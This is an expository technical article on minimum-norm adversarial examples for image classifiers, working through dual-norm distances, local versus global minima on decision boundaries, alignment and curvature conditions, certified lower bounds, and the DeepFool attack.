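# Minimum-norm adversarial examples: local and global minima in the search for the closest misclassified input

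## The problem of finding the smallest change that alters a classification

An adversarial example is an input that has been slightly and deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, show a photograph that a neural network labels "whale" and, after a small change to the pixels, "turtle". A minimum-norm adversarial example is made by the smallest change that has this effect on a given input, under a chosen measure of size. The size of that change measures how robust the classifier is at that input, since no smaller change alters its answer. The usual search algorithms follow the slope of the classifier's output, so they tend to stop at a change that no small adjustment improves, even though a quite different and smaller change may also work.

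A classifier takes an input x, a list of numbers. For a greyscale image, each number is the brightness of one pixel, from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The classifier computes a score f_k(x) for each class k and returns the class with the highest score. In many neural networks, a last step called the softmax turns these raw scores (the "logits") into probabilities. The softmax keeps their order, so the class with the highest logit also has the highest probability.

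Let c be the class that the classifier gives to the original input. The margin function is the score of c minus the highest score of any other class:

g(x) = f_c(x) − max over l ≠ c of f_l(x)

If three classes score 4.0, 2.5 and 1.0, the margin is 1.5. The classification stays the same while the margin is positive and changes once it is negative. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which two classes tie for the highest score. *SuperDeepFool* (Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli, 2023) uses this boundary to restate the problem geometrically, with the size of the smallest change equal to the distance from x to the boundary. Strictly, an attacker has to go slightly past the boundary to break the tie, but the literature mostly ignores this extra distance.

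### Measuring the size of a change

Four measures are commonly used. The table shows the value of each for the change δ = (0.3, −0.4, 0) to a three-pixel image.

| Measure | Definition | Size of δ |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of pixels that change | 2 |
| l1 | sum of the absolute changes | 0.7 |
| l2 (Euclidean) | square root of the sum of squared changes | 0.5 |
| l-infinity | largest absolute change to any pixel | 0.4 |

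The l0 count is not strictly a norm, because doubling a change does not double the count, but researchers usually group it with the others. Sizes in different norms are not comparable. A change of 0.1 to every pixel of a 28-by-28 image has l-infinity size 0.1, Euclidean size 2.8 and l1 size 78.4. Size also depends on the pixel scale. Carlini and Wagner (2016) point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that switching one grey pixel from full-on to full-off is a change of 1.0 on their scale, not 255. They also concede that no such measure matches human perception perfectly.

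### The minimum-norm problem and the fixed-budget question

With these definitions the minimum-norm problem is:

minimise ‖δ‖ subject to g(x + δ) ≤ 0 and 0 ≤ xᵢ + δᵢ ≤ 1 for every pixel i

The first condition requires the change to reach the boundary, and the second keeps the result a valid image. The true distance is the smallest ‖δ‖ that satisfies both, whichever wrong class results. An attacker who wants one particular wrong class has a harder problem. Solving that problem for each wrong class and taking the smallest resulting ‖δ‖ also gives the true distance.

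Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, first posed this search as an optimisation problem for deep networks, minimising the Euclidean norm of the change while keeping pixel values within their limits. They found the problem hard and solved an approximation of it. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, had already applied the idea to simpler classifiers. They defined the "minimal adversarial cost" of a spam filter as the smallest departure from the spammer's ideal email among the messages that the filter lets through.

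A different problem is to determine whether any adversarial example lies within a fixed radius ε of the input. An attacker minimizes the margin within that radius and then checks its sign. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017) gives a practical argument for this version. A defender can defeat an input that barely crosses the boundary by shifting the decision threshold slightly, so a real attacker would rather change the input as much as the radius allows and get a confident misclassification.

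The minimum-norm version gives more information about robustness. If the true distances of four images are 0.1, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9, then three of the four withstand every change of size 0.2 and one withstands every change of size 0.5, with no further search needed. Croce and Hein (2019) stress this advantage in *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack*, because a fixed-budget attack has to be rerun for every new radius. The robustness-perturbation curve plots the share of inputs still classified correctly against the permitted size of the change. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, prefer the whole curve to a single radius because the curves of two models can cross, in which case the choice of radius decides which model looks more robust.

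### The answer for a linear classifier

The problem has an exact solution when the margin is a linear function g(x) = w · x + b, where w is a list of weights and b is a constant. A change δ shifts the margin by w · δ, so it reaches the boundary when w · δ = −g(x). The solution is the smallest δ that satisfies this equation.

The tool for this is the dual norm. For a chosen norm ‖·‖, the dual norm of w is the largest value that |w · δ| takes over all δ of size at most 1, as *Bridging the Gap Between Adversarial Robustness and Optimization Bias* (2021) defines it. In other words, it is the most that a change of unit size can move the margin. Write D(w) for it. Then |w · δ| ≤ D(w) ‖δ‖ for every δ, which for the norms used here is Hölder's inequality. Any change that reaches the boundary therefore satisfies

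‖δ‖ ≥ g(x) / D(w)

Some δ of unit size attains the maximum in the definition of D(w). If we scale it to size g(x) / D(w) and choose the sign that lowers the margin, adding it to x gives a point on the boundary. So the distance from x to the boundary equals the margin divided by the dual norm of the weights.

The Euclidean norm is its own dual, while the l1 norm (the sum of the absolute weights) and the l-infinity norm (the largest absolute weight) are duals of each other. The geometry predates adversarial examples. In *Arbitrary-Norm Separating Plane*, Mangasarian (1997) gave a closed form for projecting a point onto a plane in any norm.

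Take two pixels, with margin g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8 and input x = (0.5, 0.5). The margin there is 0.7.

In l2, the dual norm of (3, 4) is 5, so the distance is 0.7 / 5 = 0.14. The smallest change is parallel to the weight vector and equals δ = −(0.7 / 25)(3, 4) = (−0.084, −0.112). It moves the input to (0.416, 0.388), where 3 × 0.416 + 4 × 0.388 = 2.8 and the margin is zero.

In l-infinity the dual norm is 3 + 4 = 7, so the distance is 0.7 / 7 = 0.1. Every pixel moves by 0.1 in the direction that lowers the margin, so δ = (−0.1, −0.1) and the new point is (0.4, 0.4). Chan's (2020) lecture slides, *ECE595 / STAT598*, derive this sign rule from Hölder's inequality, because the l-infinity norm is not differentiable and the usual calculus does not apply.

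The two answers are different points on the same line. The Euclidean solution has l-infinity size 0.112, larger than the minimum of 0.1, and the l-infinity solution has Euclidean size 0.141, slightly larger than the minimum of 0.14. In l1 the best change alters only the pixel with the larger weight, for a distance of 0.7 / 4 = 0.175. In general, l-infinity solutions spread the change over all the pixels, while l1 solutions concentrate it on a few.

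For the fixed-budget question, the lowest value of a linear margin within radius ε is g(x) − ε D(w), which *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks* (2020) proves as a lemma. At an l-infinity radius of 0.05, the lowest margin in the example is 0.7 − 0.05 × 7 = 0.35. The lowest margin reaches zero exactly when ε equals the true distance, so in the linear case answering either question also answers the other.

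Even here there are two complications, the first of which is that pixel values have limits. For the same classifier and the input (1, 0.02), the margin is 0.28 and the Euclidean formula gives 0.056, but that change would push the second pixel to about −0.025. Setting that pixel back to 0 leaves the margin positive, at about 0.1. The closest valid point is (0.933, 0), at distance 0.070. The formula still gives a lower bound, since limits can only rule changes out. *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017) solves the problem with pixel limits exactly for l1, l2 and l-infinity, in roughly the time it takes to sort the pixels.

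The second is the presence of several classes. Each other class j has its own flat boundary with c, at a distance equal to the difference in scores divided by the dual norm of the difference in weights. The true distance is the smallest of these. The class with the second-highest score need not have the nearest boundary. For example, a class that scores 1 below c with a dual norm of 5 has its boundary at distance 0.2, while a class that scores 2 below c with a dual norm of 20 has its boundary at distance 0.1.

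### Local and global minima

Neural networks are not linear, and the formula then describes only the approximation that the gradient gives at one point. A network with a single input is enough to show what goes wrong. Its building block is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which passes positive numbers through and replaces negative ones with zero. The margin of the example network is

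g(x) = 1.2 − ReLU(x) − 2 ReLU(−x − 0.2)

and the input is x = 0.1. The example has no pixel limits.

| x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(−x − 0.2) | g(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| −0.1 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.1 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 |

The boundary consists of two points, 1.2 at distance 1.1 and −0.8 at distance 0.9, so the true distance to the boundary is 0.9. At the input, x = 0.1, the margin is 1.1 and its slope is −1. Dividing the margin by the size of the slope predicts a boundary point 1.1 to the right, which is exactly correct because the network is linear for all positive x. A search that follows the gradient therefore reaches 1.2, which is a valid adversarial example but not the closest one. To the left of the input, the margin rises to 1.2, stays flat until −0.2, and then falls twice as steeply as it does on the right,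 because the second unit becomes active. That unit outputs zero at x = 0.1 and contributes nothing to the gradient there, so the gradient gives no information about the closer boundary point.

A local minimum is a boundary point closer to the input x than all nearby boundary points. The global minimum is the closest boundary point overall. In the example, both boundary points are local minima because each is isolated, and −0.8 is the global one. With two input variables, the boundary is a curve, and the distance from x rises and falls along it, with a local minimum at each low point. Where the curve is smooth, the Euclidean change from x to any local minimum meets the curve at a right angle, so the angle can't be used to identify the global minimum.

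Biggio and colleagues describe another way a search can fail. Gradient descent on the score can stop where the margin is still positive, in which case it finds no adversarial example. This happens to a search that starts in the flat stretch between −0.2 and 0.

In a ReLU network, the search for the global minimum is finite. The input space divides into a finite number of linear regions, sets of inputs on which the network behaves as one linear function. The example has three regions: below −0.2, from −0.2 to 0, and above 0. Finding the closest boundary point within each region is a linear problem. The smallest change is 0.9 in the first region and 1.1 in the third, and the second contains no boundary point. *Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (2019) notes that solving every region and keeping the smallest change gives the exact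 answer, but the number of regions is an obstacle. Croce and Hein describe the general problem as NP-hard, meaning that no efficient method is known that works in every case, and exact solvers do not scale to the large networks in common use. This is why *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) calls a local solution "the best one can hope for" from a practical search for the closest boundary point, though this is too pessimistic for small networks, where exact solvers can be practical.

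### Upper and lower bounds on the true distance

The size of any successful change is an upper bound on the true distance. In the example, the change at 1.2 shows that the true distance is at most 1.1. Checking that a change succeeds takes one evaluation of the network, however the attacker found it, and a smaller successful change gives a tighter bound. The gap between the bound and the true distance depends on the quality of the search. Scionis and colleagues build their curves from such distances, so the curves can overstate a model's robustness but not understate it.

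A lower bound is a radius within which no adversarial example exists. Proving one requires an argument that covers every input in that radius, including those that no search has visited. In the example network, the margin starts at 1.1 and never changes faster than 2 per unit of distance, so it cannot reach zero in a distance of less than 1.1 / 2 = 0.55. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, draw this argument as a double cone, in which the margin near the input must stay between two straight lines that pass through its starting value with the steepest possible slopes up and down. The true distance, 0.9, lies between the proved bound of 0.55 and the distance of 1.1 that the gradient search found. Hein and Andriushchenko want guarantees of this kind for safety-critical systems because such guarantees hold against every method of altering the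 input, as well as against noise and faulty sensors.

A failed attack establishes neither bound. Suppose we test whether the example network withstands all changes of size up to 1.0. Gradient descent moves right from 0.1 and stops at 1.1, the edge of the permitted range, where the margin is still positive at 0.1. Yet every input from −0.9 up to −0.8 is also within the permitted range and changes the classification.

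## What the gradient shows at a closest boundary point

An attack that reaches the decision boundary gives an upper bound on the true distance from the input to the boundary. The gradient at the point it reached shows whether a small move along the boundary would lower that bound. If no small move would, the point is a local minimum. Except for a few special kinds of model, the gradient at that point can't show whether it is also the global minimum, because that depends on the shape of the rest of the boundary.

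### The alignment condition in the Euclidean norm

Let p = x + δ be a boundary point, and assume for now that the margin function g is smooth near p and has a nonzero gradient there. The gradient ∇g(p) is the list of g's slopes with respect to each pixel. The margin is zero all along the boundary, so the gradient is perpendicular to the boundary. If δ is not parallel to the gradient, it has a component along the boundary. Moving p along the boundary in the opposite direction to that component shortens the perturbation, so p cannot be a local minimum.

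Lagrange multipliers turn this argument into equations. Minimising ½‖δ‖² gives the same point as minimising ‖δ‖ and has a simpler derivative. We add the constraint, multiplied by an unknown number λ:

L(δ, λ) = ½‖δ‖² + λ g(x + δ)

At a local minimum all the derivatives of L are zero, which gives

δ = −λ ∇g(x + δ) and g(x + δ) = 0

For an image with n pixels, these are n + 1 equations in n + 1 unknowns. The first is the alignment condition. Taking lengths on both sides shows that the absolute value of λ is the distance from x to p divided by the length of the margin's gradient at p. That gradient is unknown until p is found. In a linear classifier it equals the gradient at x, so one step from x is enough to reach p, but in a neural network the two gradients can point in different directions.

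At the global minimum λ is positive, so the perturbation points in the direction in which the margin decreases fastest. Brau, Rossolini and colleagues (2022) prove this in *On the Minimal Adversarial Perturbation for Deep Neural Networks* by following the straight line from x to p. The margin cannot reach zero before p, since the point where it did would be a closer boundary point. The margin is therefore positive until p and must be decreasing as the line reaches p. The same holds at any local minimum that the straight line from x reaches without crossing the boundary first.

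With several classes, the relevant gradient is that of f_c − f_j, where j is the class that ties with c at p. For p to be on the decision boundary, no third class may score higher than these two there. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (Alexandr, Duan and Montúfar, 2026) gives the full conditions, with an extra multiplier for each remaining class, and proves that a search for the global minimum can ignore those classes. If a third class did score higher at p, the line from x to p would already have left class c at a closer point. This argument does not cover local minima, so anyone who finds an aligned point farther out still has to check the other classes.

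### Curvature, and an ellipse with four aligned points

Alignment alone does not distinguish a minimum from a maximum. Take a classifier with two inputs and margin

g(x₁, x₂) = 1 − x₁²/4 − (x₂ − 0.2)²

and put the input at the origin, where the margin is 0.96. The example has no pixel limits. The boundary is an ellipse with centre (0, 0.2), 4 wide and 2 high. Points inside it keep the original class and points outside it are adversarial.

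The gradient is (−x₁/2, −2(x₂ − 0.2)), so the alignment condition becomes

x₁ = λx₁/2 and x₂ = 2λ(x₂ − 0.2)

The first equation holds if x₁ = 0 or λ = 2. If x₁ = 0, the boundary equation gives x₂ = −0.8 (with λ = 0.4) or x₂ = 1.2 (with λ = 0.6). If λ = 2, the second equation gives x₂ = 0.267 and the boundary equation gives x₁ = ±1.996. All four points satisfy the alignment condition exactly.

We classify an aligned point p by comparing its distance from the input with the boundary's radius of curvature at p, which is the radius of the circle that best fits the boundary there. When the centre of this circle is on the input's side of the boundary, p is a local minimum if the input is closer to p than the centre is, because the boundary near p then stays outside the circle drawn around the input through p. If the input is farther from p than the centre is, the boundary bends inside the circle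 around the input, so neighbouring boundary points are closer to the input than p is. Where the boundary is flat or curves away from the input, an aligned point is always a local minimum.

In symbols, let H be the matrix of second derivatives of g at p, and let t be a direction of length 1 along the boundary. An aligned point is a local minimum if

1 + λ tᵀHt > 0 for every such t

When λ is positive and the boundary curves around the input with radius of curvature ρ in the direction t, the left side equals 1 − ‖δ‖/ρ. A negative value in any direction rules out a minimum. If no value is negative but some are zero, higher derivatives determine whether the point is a minimum. The boundary has only one tangent direction at each point when the input has two dimensions, but it has 783 independent ones when the input has 784 pixels, so an aligned point can be a minimum along some directions and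 a maximum along others.

| Aligned point | Distance | λ | Radius of curvature | 1 + λ tᵀHt | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, −0.8) | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4 | 0.8 | global minimum |
| (0, 1.2) | 1.2 | 0.6 | 4 | 0.7 | local minimum |
| (1.996, 0.267) | 2.013 | 2 | 0.51 | −2.95 | local maximum |
| (−1.996, 0.267) | 2.013 | 2 | 0.51 | −2.95 | local maximum |

Curvature therefore distinguishes the two minima from the two maxima, but not the minimum at distance 0.8 from the one at distance 1.2. The margin function is symmetric about the line x₂ = 0.2, so its shape around (0, 1.2) is the mirror image of its shape around (0, −0.8). At both points, the gradient has length 2 and the radius of curvature is 4. Higher derivatives also match, apart from signs that the reflection reverses. An attack that stops at (0, 1.2) has found a perturbation 50% larger than necessary, even though the point passes every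 local test.

The distance of 1.2 doesn't show whether (0, 1.2) is the global minimum, because 1.2 is the correct minimum distance for other models that are identical near that point. For example, if we stretch the lower half of the ellipse down to −2.8 and leave the upper half unchanged, the closest point on the new lower half is at distance 1.99, so (0, 1.2) becomes the global minimum.

### How many aligned points there can be

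Alexandr and colleagues count the solutions of the alignment equations for networks whose activation functions are powers, such as z² or z³, instead of ReLUs. The boundary is then the zero set of a polynomial, and the number of solutions is known in algebraic geometry as the Euclidean distance degree. This number includes complex solutions, which do not correspond to real images, because without them it would not be the same for almost every input. For a general ellipse or hyperbola in two dimensions, it is 4.

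For a network with n inputs, one hidden layer of h units, activation z^d and typical weights, Alexandr and colleagues prove that the number is

d × (1 + (d − 1) + (d − 1)² + … + (d − 1)^(m−1)), where m is the smaller of n and h

With squares (d = 2) this is only 2m. With cubes (d = 3) it is 3(2^m − 1), which gives 45 for m = 4. For a 28-by-28 image and at least 784 hidden units, the formula for cubes gives about 3 × 10^236.

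Most of these solutions are complex. For random networks of infinite width with a single input, the expected number of real solutions is d / √(2d − 1), or 5/3 when d = 5. With n inputs, Alexandr and colleagues bound the expected number by a constant times d^(n/2), roughly the square root of the full count. But the constant depends on n, so the bound does not show how quickly the number of real solutions grows with image size. Some real solutions are maxima or saddle points, so there are fewer local minima than real solutions.

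The number of real solutions also depends on the input. It changes when the input crosses a curve called the evolute. For an input on this curve, the distance to some aligned point equals the radius of curvature there, which is the case the test above leaves undecided. Alexandr and colleagues study a small quadratic network whose boundary is a hyperbola and find two real aligned points from the input (0, 0) but four from (10, 0). In the ellipse example, the origin lies inside the evolute and has four aligned points. The input (1.8, 0.2), near the right-hand tip, lies outside it and has two, the closest point at distance 0.2 and the farthest at 3.8. Any local minimum a search finds from that input is therefore the global one.

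### Other norms and pixel limits

In other norms the perturbation is generally not parallel to the gradient. The condition that replaces alignment is

−∇g(p) · δ = D(∇g(p)) ‖δ‖

where D is the dual norm. This is Hölder's inequality with equality: δ must lower the linearised margin as much as any perturbation of its size can. If it did not, some smaller perturbation δ′ would lower the linearised margin further, and a short step from δ towards δ′ would both shorten the perturbation and push the margin below zero.

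In l1, equality requires all the change to fall on the pixels where the gradient is largest in absolute value. In l-infinity, it requires every pixel with a non-zero gradient to change by the full amount ‖δ‖, in the direction that lowers the margin. *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* proves the l-infinity condition separately by perturbing the pixels one group at a time.

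A local minimum in one norm can be a local maximum in another. For the ellipse, the l-infinity minima are the points where both coordinates change by the same amount. The two closest are (0.731, −0.731) and (−0.731, −0.731), both at distance 0.731, and two more local minima lie on the upper half at distance 1.051. The Euclidean global minimum (0, −0.8) also satisfies the l-infinity condition, since the slope in x₁ is zero there, but it is a local maximum in the l-infinity norm. Moving along the boundary from that point in either direction leads closer to the horizontal axis, which reduces the largest coordinate change.

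Pixel limits alter the condition again. In the Euclidean norm, a pixel that ends strictly between 0 and 1 still obeys δᵢ = −λ ∂g/∂xᵢ, with the same λ for all such pixels. A pixel that ends at a limit may change by less, provided that the equation would have pushed it past the limit. Together these rules say that

p = clip(x − λ ∇g(p))

where "clip" sets negative values to 0 and values above 1 to 1.

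In the pixel-limit example from the previous section, g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.8 with input (1, 0.02), λ would be 0.28 / 25 = 0.0112 without limits. That is too small to reach the boundary once the second pixel stops at 0. Raising λ to 0.0222 moves the first pixel farther and gives the closest valid point, (0.933, 0). Croce and Hein compute this limited projection exactly in their attack, and they note that DeepFool projects without limits and clips afterwards.

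The correct perturbation δ in this example, (−0.067, −0.02), is not parallel to the gradient (3, 4). The cosine of the angle between δ and the direction of steepest descent is 0.80, whereas perfect alignment would give 1. Checking alignment without accounting for pixel limits would therefore make an exact global minimum look like a poor solution. Pixels in stored images can also take only a fixed number of levels, typically 256, so real image files satisfy these equations only approximately. Brau and colleagues mention this restriction but set it aside.

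### Checking alignment on real networks

Researchers can measure alignment with one gradient computation at the boundary point. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues use the cosine to show that DeepFool often stops at points that are not minimal. It is harder to decide how much misalignment to accept. In the Euclidean norm, *Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* accepts a point if its margin is within 0.1 of zero and the cosine exceeds 0.8. Croce and Hein's attack found points that met both criteria for over 90% of correctly classified images.

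A cosine of 0.8 is an angle of about 37 degrees. If the boundary were flat around such a point, a perturbation 20% smaller would reach it. Every point on the upper half of the ellipse passes the test, since the cosine there never falls below 0.85. The threshold is stricter than it looks in an image with thousands of pixels, because two unrelated directions are then almost perpendicular, but meeting it still does not establish that a point is a local minimum.

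For l-infinity, the paper's test has three parts. The margin must again be within 0.1 of zero, more than 90% of the pixels with the largest change must have moved against their slope, and more than 80% of the other pixels must have a slope below 0.1 in absolute value. Croce and Hein's attack met this standard for about 85% of correctly classified images after 100 iterations. After 20 iterations, its points met the first two requirements, but almost none met the third. So a point can be on the boundary and have the right signs while a closer adversarial example still exists nearby.

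### Kinks in ReLU networks

These derivations assume a smooth margin function. In *Understanding the Geometry of Deep Learning with Decision Boundary Volume*, Burfitt, Brodzki and Dłotko (2026) state that a two-class network with smooth activation functions has a smooth boundary with probability 1 after gradient descent from random initial weights. With more classes, the boundary consists of smooth pieces that meet at edges. A ReLU network's boundary has further edges where it passes from one linear region to the next, and the gradient does not exist at these further edges.

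Inside a linear region the boundary is flat, so the second derivatives are zero and every aligned point is a local minimum. Two simple margin functions show what can happen at a kink. The input is again the origin, and a ReLU network can compute |x₁| as ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(−x₁).

The first is g = 1 − x₂ + 0.5|x₁|. Its adversarial region is a wedge that points down at the input, and the tip, (0, 1), is the closest boundary point. The gradient is (0.5, −1) just to the right of the tip and (−0.5, −1) just to the left. Neither is parallel to the perturbation (0, 1), and the cosine from either side is only 0.89. The average of the two gradients, (0, −1), is parallel to it. In general, the alignment condition at a kink requires some weighted average of the gradients in the adjoining regions to be parallel to the perturbation.

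The second function is g = 1 − x₂ − 0.5|x₁|. Its safe region, where the classification is unchanged, is shaped like a roof over the input. The ridge at (0, 1) satisfies the averaged condition, as the tip of the wedge did, but it is a local maximum of distance along the boundary, at distance 1. The closest points are (0.4, 0.8) and (−0.4, 0.8), one on each slope of the roof, at distance 0.894. The averaged condition therefore does not distinguish a minimum from a maximum, and a ReLU network has no curvature that could do so. Distinguishing them requires checking the boundary in each adjoining region.

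*The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues, 2026) notes that the edges between linear regions have measure zero, so a randomly chosen input almost never lies on one. But a closest boundary point is not chosen at random. In the wedge example, the tip is the closest point for every input on the horizontal axis between −0.5 and 0.5. The closest point can therefore be a kink for a substantial share of inputs, and a test that requires perfect alignment will wrongly reject it.

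### When a local minimum must be global

A local minimum is global if the adversarial region, the set of inputs where g ≤ 0, is convex. A convex region contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. Suppose p is a local minimum and some adversarial point q is closer to the original input. Every point on the line from p to q is then adversarial, and every one except p is closer to the original input than p is. Some of these points are arbitrarily near p, so p cannot be a local minimum. The argument works in every norm, and in the Euclidean norm it also shows that the closest point is unique.

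The adversarial region is convex whenever the margin is a convex function, one whose graph never dips below its tangent planes. A single gradient at the input then also gives a guarantee: the true distance is at least g(x) / D(∇g(x)), because the margin cannot fall faster than its tangent plane at the input. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) builds two-class models on this principle and obtains closed-form guarantees in every lp norm. The guarantees cover inputs of only one class. For inputs of the other class, the convex region is the safe one.

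Even if the safe region is convex, a local minimum may not be global, because the distance from an input inside the region to the boundary can have a local minimum on every side. The inside of the ellipse is convex, and it has a local minimum at 1.2 that is not global. The roof is also convex, and an input slightly to the right of centre has a local minimum on each slope, but only the right-hand one is global.

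ReLU networks allow a different test, which Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, state as a lemma. It compares two distances that both follow from the linear function that the network computes around x:

- d_B is the distance from x to the edge of its linear region. Each hidden unit switches on or off at a flat surface, whose distance is the absolute value of the unit's input divided by the dual norm of its weights in that region. The smallest of these distances is d_B.
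- d_D is the distance from x to the decision boundary that the network would have if the same linear function applied everywhere.

If d_D ≤ d_B, then d_D is the true distance. The point that attains it lies inside the linear region or on its edge, where the linear function is correct, and any boundary point outside the region is at least d_B away. If d_D > d_B, the test shows only that the true distance is at least d_B.

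The one-input network from the previous section, with boundary points at 1.2 and −0.8 and units that switch at 0 and −0.2, illustrates both cases. At x = 1.0, d_D is 0.2 and d_B is 1.0, so 0.2 is the true distance. At x = 0.1, d_D is 1.1 and d_B is 0.1, so the test gives a lower bound of 0.1 but does not determine whether the boundary point at distance 1.1 is the global minimum. It is not, because the boundary point at −0.8 is only 0.9 away.

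In ordinary networks the linear regions are so small that the second case usually applies. Croce and colleagues therefore add a training penalty that grows when d_B or d_D falls below a chosen threshold. This pushes both the edges of the linear region and the decision boundary away from the training images. Setting a higher threshold for d_B than for d_D makes the favourable case more common. With this training, the lemma gave the exact distance for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset. The lemma is therefore useful mainly for networks trained to satisfy it.

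For smooth networks, a limit on curvature can play the same part. Singla and Feizi (2020), in *Second-Order Provable Defenses against Adversarial Attacks*, start from a number m, normally negative, such that the second derivative of the margin is at least m in every direction and at every input. Let p be an aligned boundary point with a positive multiplier λ no larger than −1/m. The function

h(q) = ½‖q − x‖² + λ g(q)

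is then convex, because the distance term contributes a second derivative of 1 and the margin term can subtract at most 1. Alignment means that the slope of h is zero at p, so p is the lowest point of h. On the boundary g is zero and h is simply half the squared distance. No boundary point can therefore be closer than p.

For the ellipse, m = −2, so the largest permitted multiplier is 0.5. The point at distance 0.8 has λ = 0.4 and passes the test, which proves that it is the global minimum. The point at distance 1.2 has λ = 0.6 and fails. This is consistent with the earlier conclusion that local information cannot separate the two points, because m has to hold at every input. Failing the test does not prove that a closer point exists. On the ellipse with the stretched lower half, m is still −2 and the point at 1.2 still fails, although it is now the global minimum.

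Singla and Feizi tried the method on MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28 images of handwritten digits, using networks with 1,024 sigmoid units per hidden layer. They trained each network with and without a penalty on curvature.

| Layers | Accuracy, ordinary training | Closest point proved | Accuracy with curvature penalty | Closest point proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 98.77% | 2.24% | 98.30% | 44.17% |
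| 3 | 98.52% | 0.12% | 97.60% | 22.59% |
| 4 | 98.22% | 0.01% | 95.24% | 19.53% |

With ordinary training, the proof almost never succeeds, and it succeeds less often in deeper networks. This is partly because Singla and Feizi calculate the curvature limit by multiplying the norms of the layers' weights, which increasingly overestimates the true curvature as layers are added. The penalty keeps that estimate small but lowers accuracy by half a percentage point with two layers and three points with four.

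The figures also overstate what the method proves about the true distance, because by default Singla and Feizi consider only the class with the second-highest score. Another class's boundary may be closer.

### Ties and jumps

The closest boundary point need not be unique. If the input in the ellipse example moves from the origin up to the centre, (0, 0.2), the boundary points directly above and below it are both at distance 1. Every input on the horizontal line between (−1.5, 0.2) and (1.5, 0.2) also has two closest points.

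Such ties cannot happen close to a smooth boundary. Brau and colleagues rely on a standard result, the tubular neighbourhood theorem. For a smooth boundary of limited extent, it guarantees a distance σ₀ such that every input less than σ₀ from the boundary has exactly one closest point. Within this band, except on the boundary itself, the distance is a smooth function of the input and its gradient points directly away from the closest point. For the ellipse, σ₀ is 0.5 because the line of ties comes within 0.5 of the boundary at its two ends. The origin, at distance 0.8, lies outside the band but still has a unique closest point, so being within σ₀ of the boundary is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary.

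An input inside the band has a unique closest point, but it can also have other local minima. For example, the input (0, 0.9) is inside the band and has its closest point 0.3 above it and another local minimum 1.7 below. The band guarantees that an aligned point less than σ₀ from the input is the global minimum. As an input moves straight inward from a boundary point, that point remains the closest until the input leaves the band.

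However, σ₀ is unknown for a real network and may be zero. Brau and colleagues assume that the classifier is infinitely differentiable, that its gradient is never zero on the boundary, and that the boundary stays within a finite region. They acknowledge that these assumptions do not hold in general, but argue that a suitable smooth function can replace the network over the relevant range of inputs. In the roof example, an input directly below the ridge has two closest points, one on each slope, no matter how near the ridge it is, so no band of positive width exists. Smoothing the roof by rounding off the ridge creates a band, but σ₀ can then be no larger than the radius of the rounding.

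Ties also explain why the closest point can jump when the model changes. Suppose the ellipse in the example is centred at (0, s) instead of (0, 0.2), with the input still at the origin. The closest point is (0, −0.99) when s = 0.01 and (0, 0.99) when s = −0.01. Shifting the boundary by 0.02 therefore moves the closest point by 1.98, although the true distance is 0.99 in both cases. The true distance never changes by more than the boundary shifts.

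*Exploring and Exploiting Decision Boundary Dynamics for Adversarial Robustness* gives a formula for how fast the distance to the boundary grows as the weights change during training. It divides the rate at which the margin rises at the closest point by the dual norm of the gradient there. In the ellipse example, raising s lowers the margin at (0, −0.8) at a rate of 2, and the gradient there has length 2. The distance therefore shrinks at a rate of 1, as expected when the whole boundary moves up.

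The formula also holds at a local minimum, and for (0, 1.2) it correctly gives a distance growing at a rate of 1. A program that tracks only that point would report that the model is becoming more robust at this input, even though the true distance is falling. The paper also warns that a local minimum can disappear when pieces of the boundary merge or vanish, and that the calculated speed typically goes to infinity as this happens.

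## Attacks that linearise the decision boundary

For a linear classifier, one formula gives the closest boundary point. Four attacks extend this formula to neural networks by replacing the margin function with its tangent at the current point, the linear function that has the same value and gradient there. The tangent is zero on a flat surface, called the tangent boundary below, which each attack uses to choose its next point. The attacks differ mainly in which point they project onto this surface. Projecting the current point gives a short route to the boundary, while projecting the original input gives a small perturbation.

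### DeepFool

Write x for the original input and z for the current point. DeepFool, the attack that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues introduced, starts at z = x and repeats the step

z ← z − (g(z) / ‖∇g(z)‖²) ∇g(z)

until the classification changes. Each step is the shortest Euclidean move from z to the tangent boundary. The l-infinity version uses the linear formula for that norm instead. With several classes, DeepFool computes one tangent boundary for each other class and moves to the nearest, so it may head for a different class at each step. The steps often converge to the boundary without crossing it, and the algorithm therefore multiplies the final perturbation by 1.02.

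For two classes, DeepFool's update is Newton's method for solving g(z) = 0, a single equation with many unknowns. Newton's method looks for any solution, and after the first step nothing in the formula depends on the distance from x. The points where DeepFool settles therefore satisfy only the condition that they lie on the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues call the algorithm greedy and acknowledge that it may miss the smallest perturbation, but they believe its results are good approximations.

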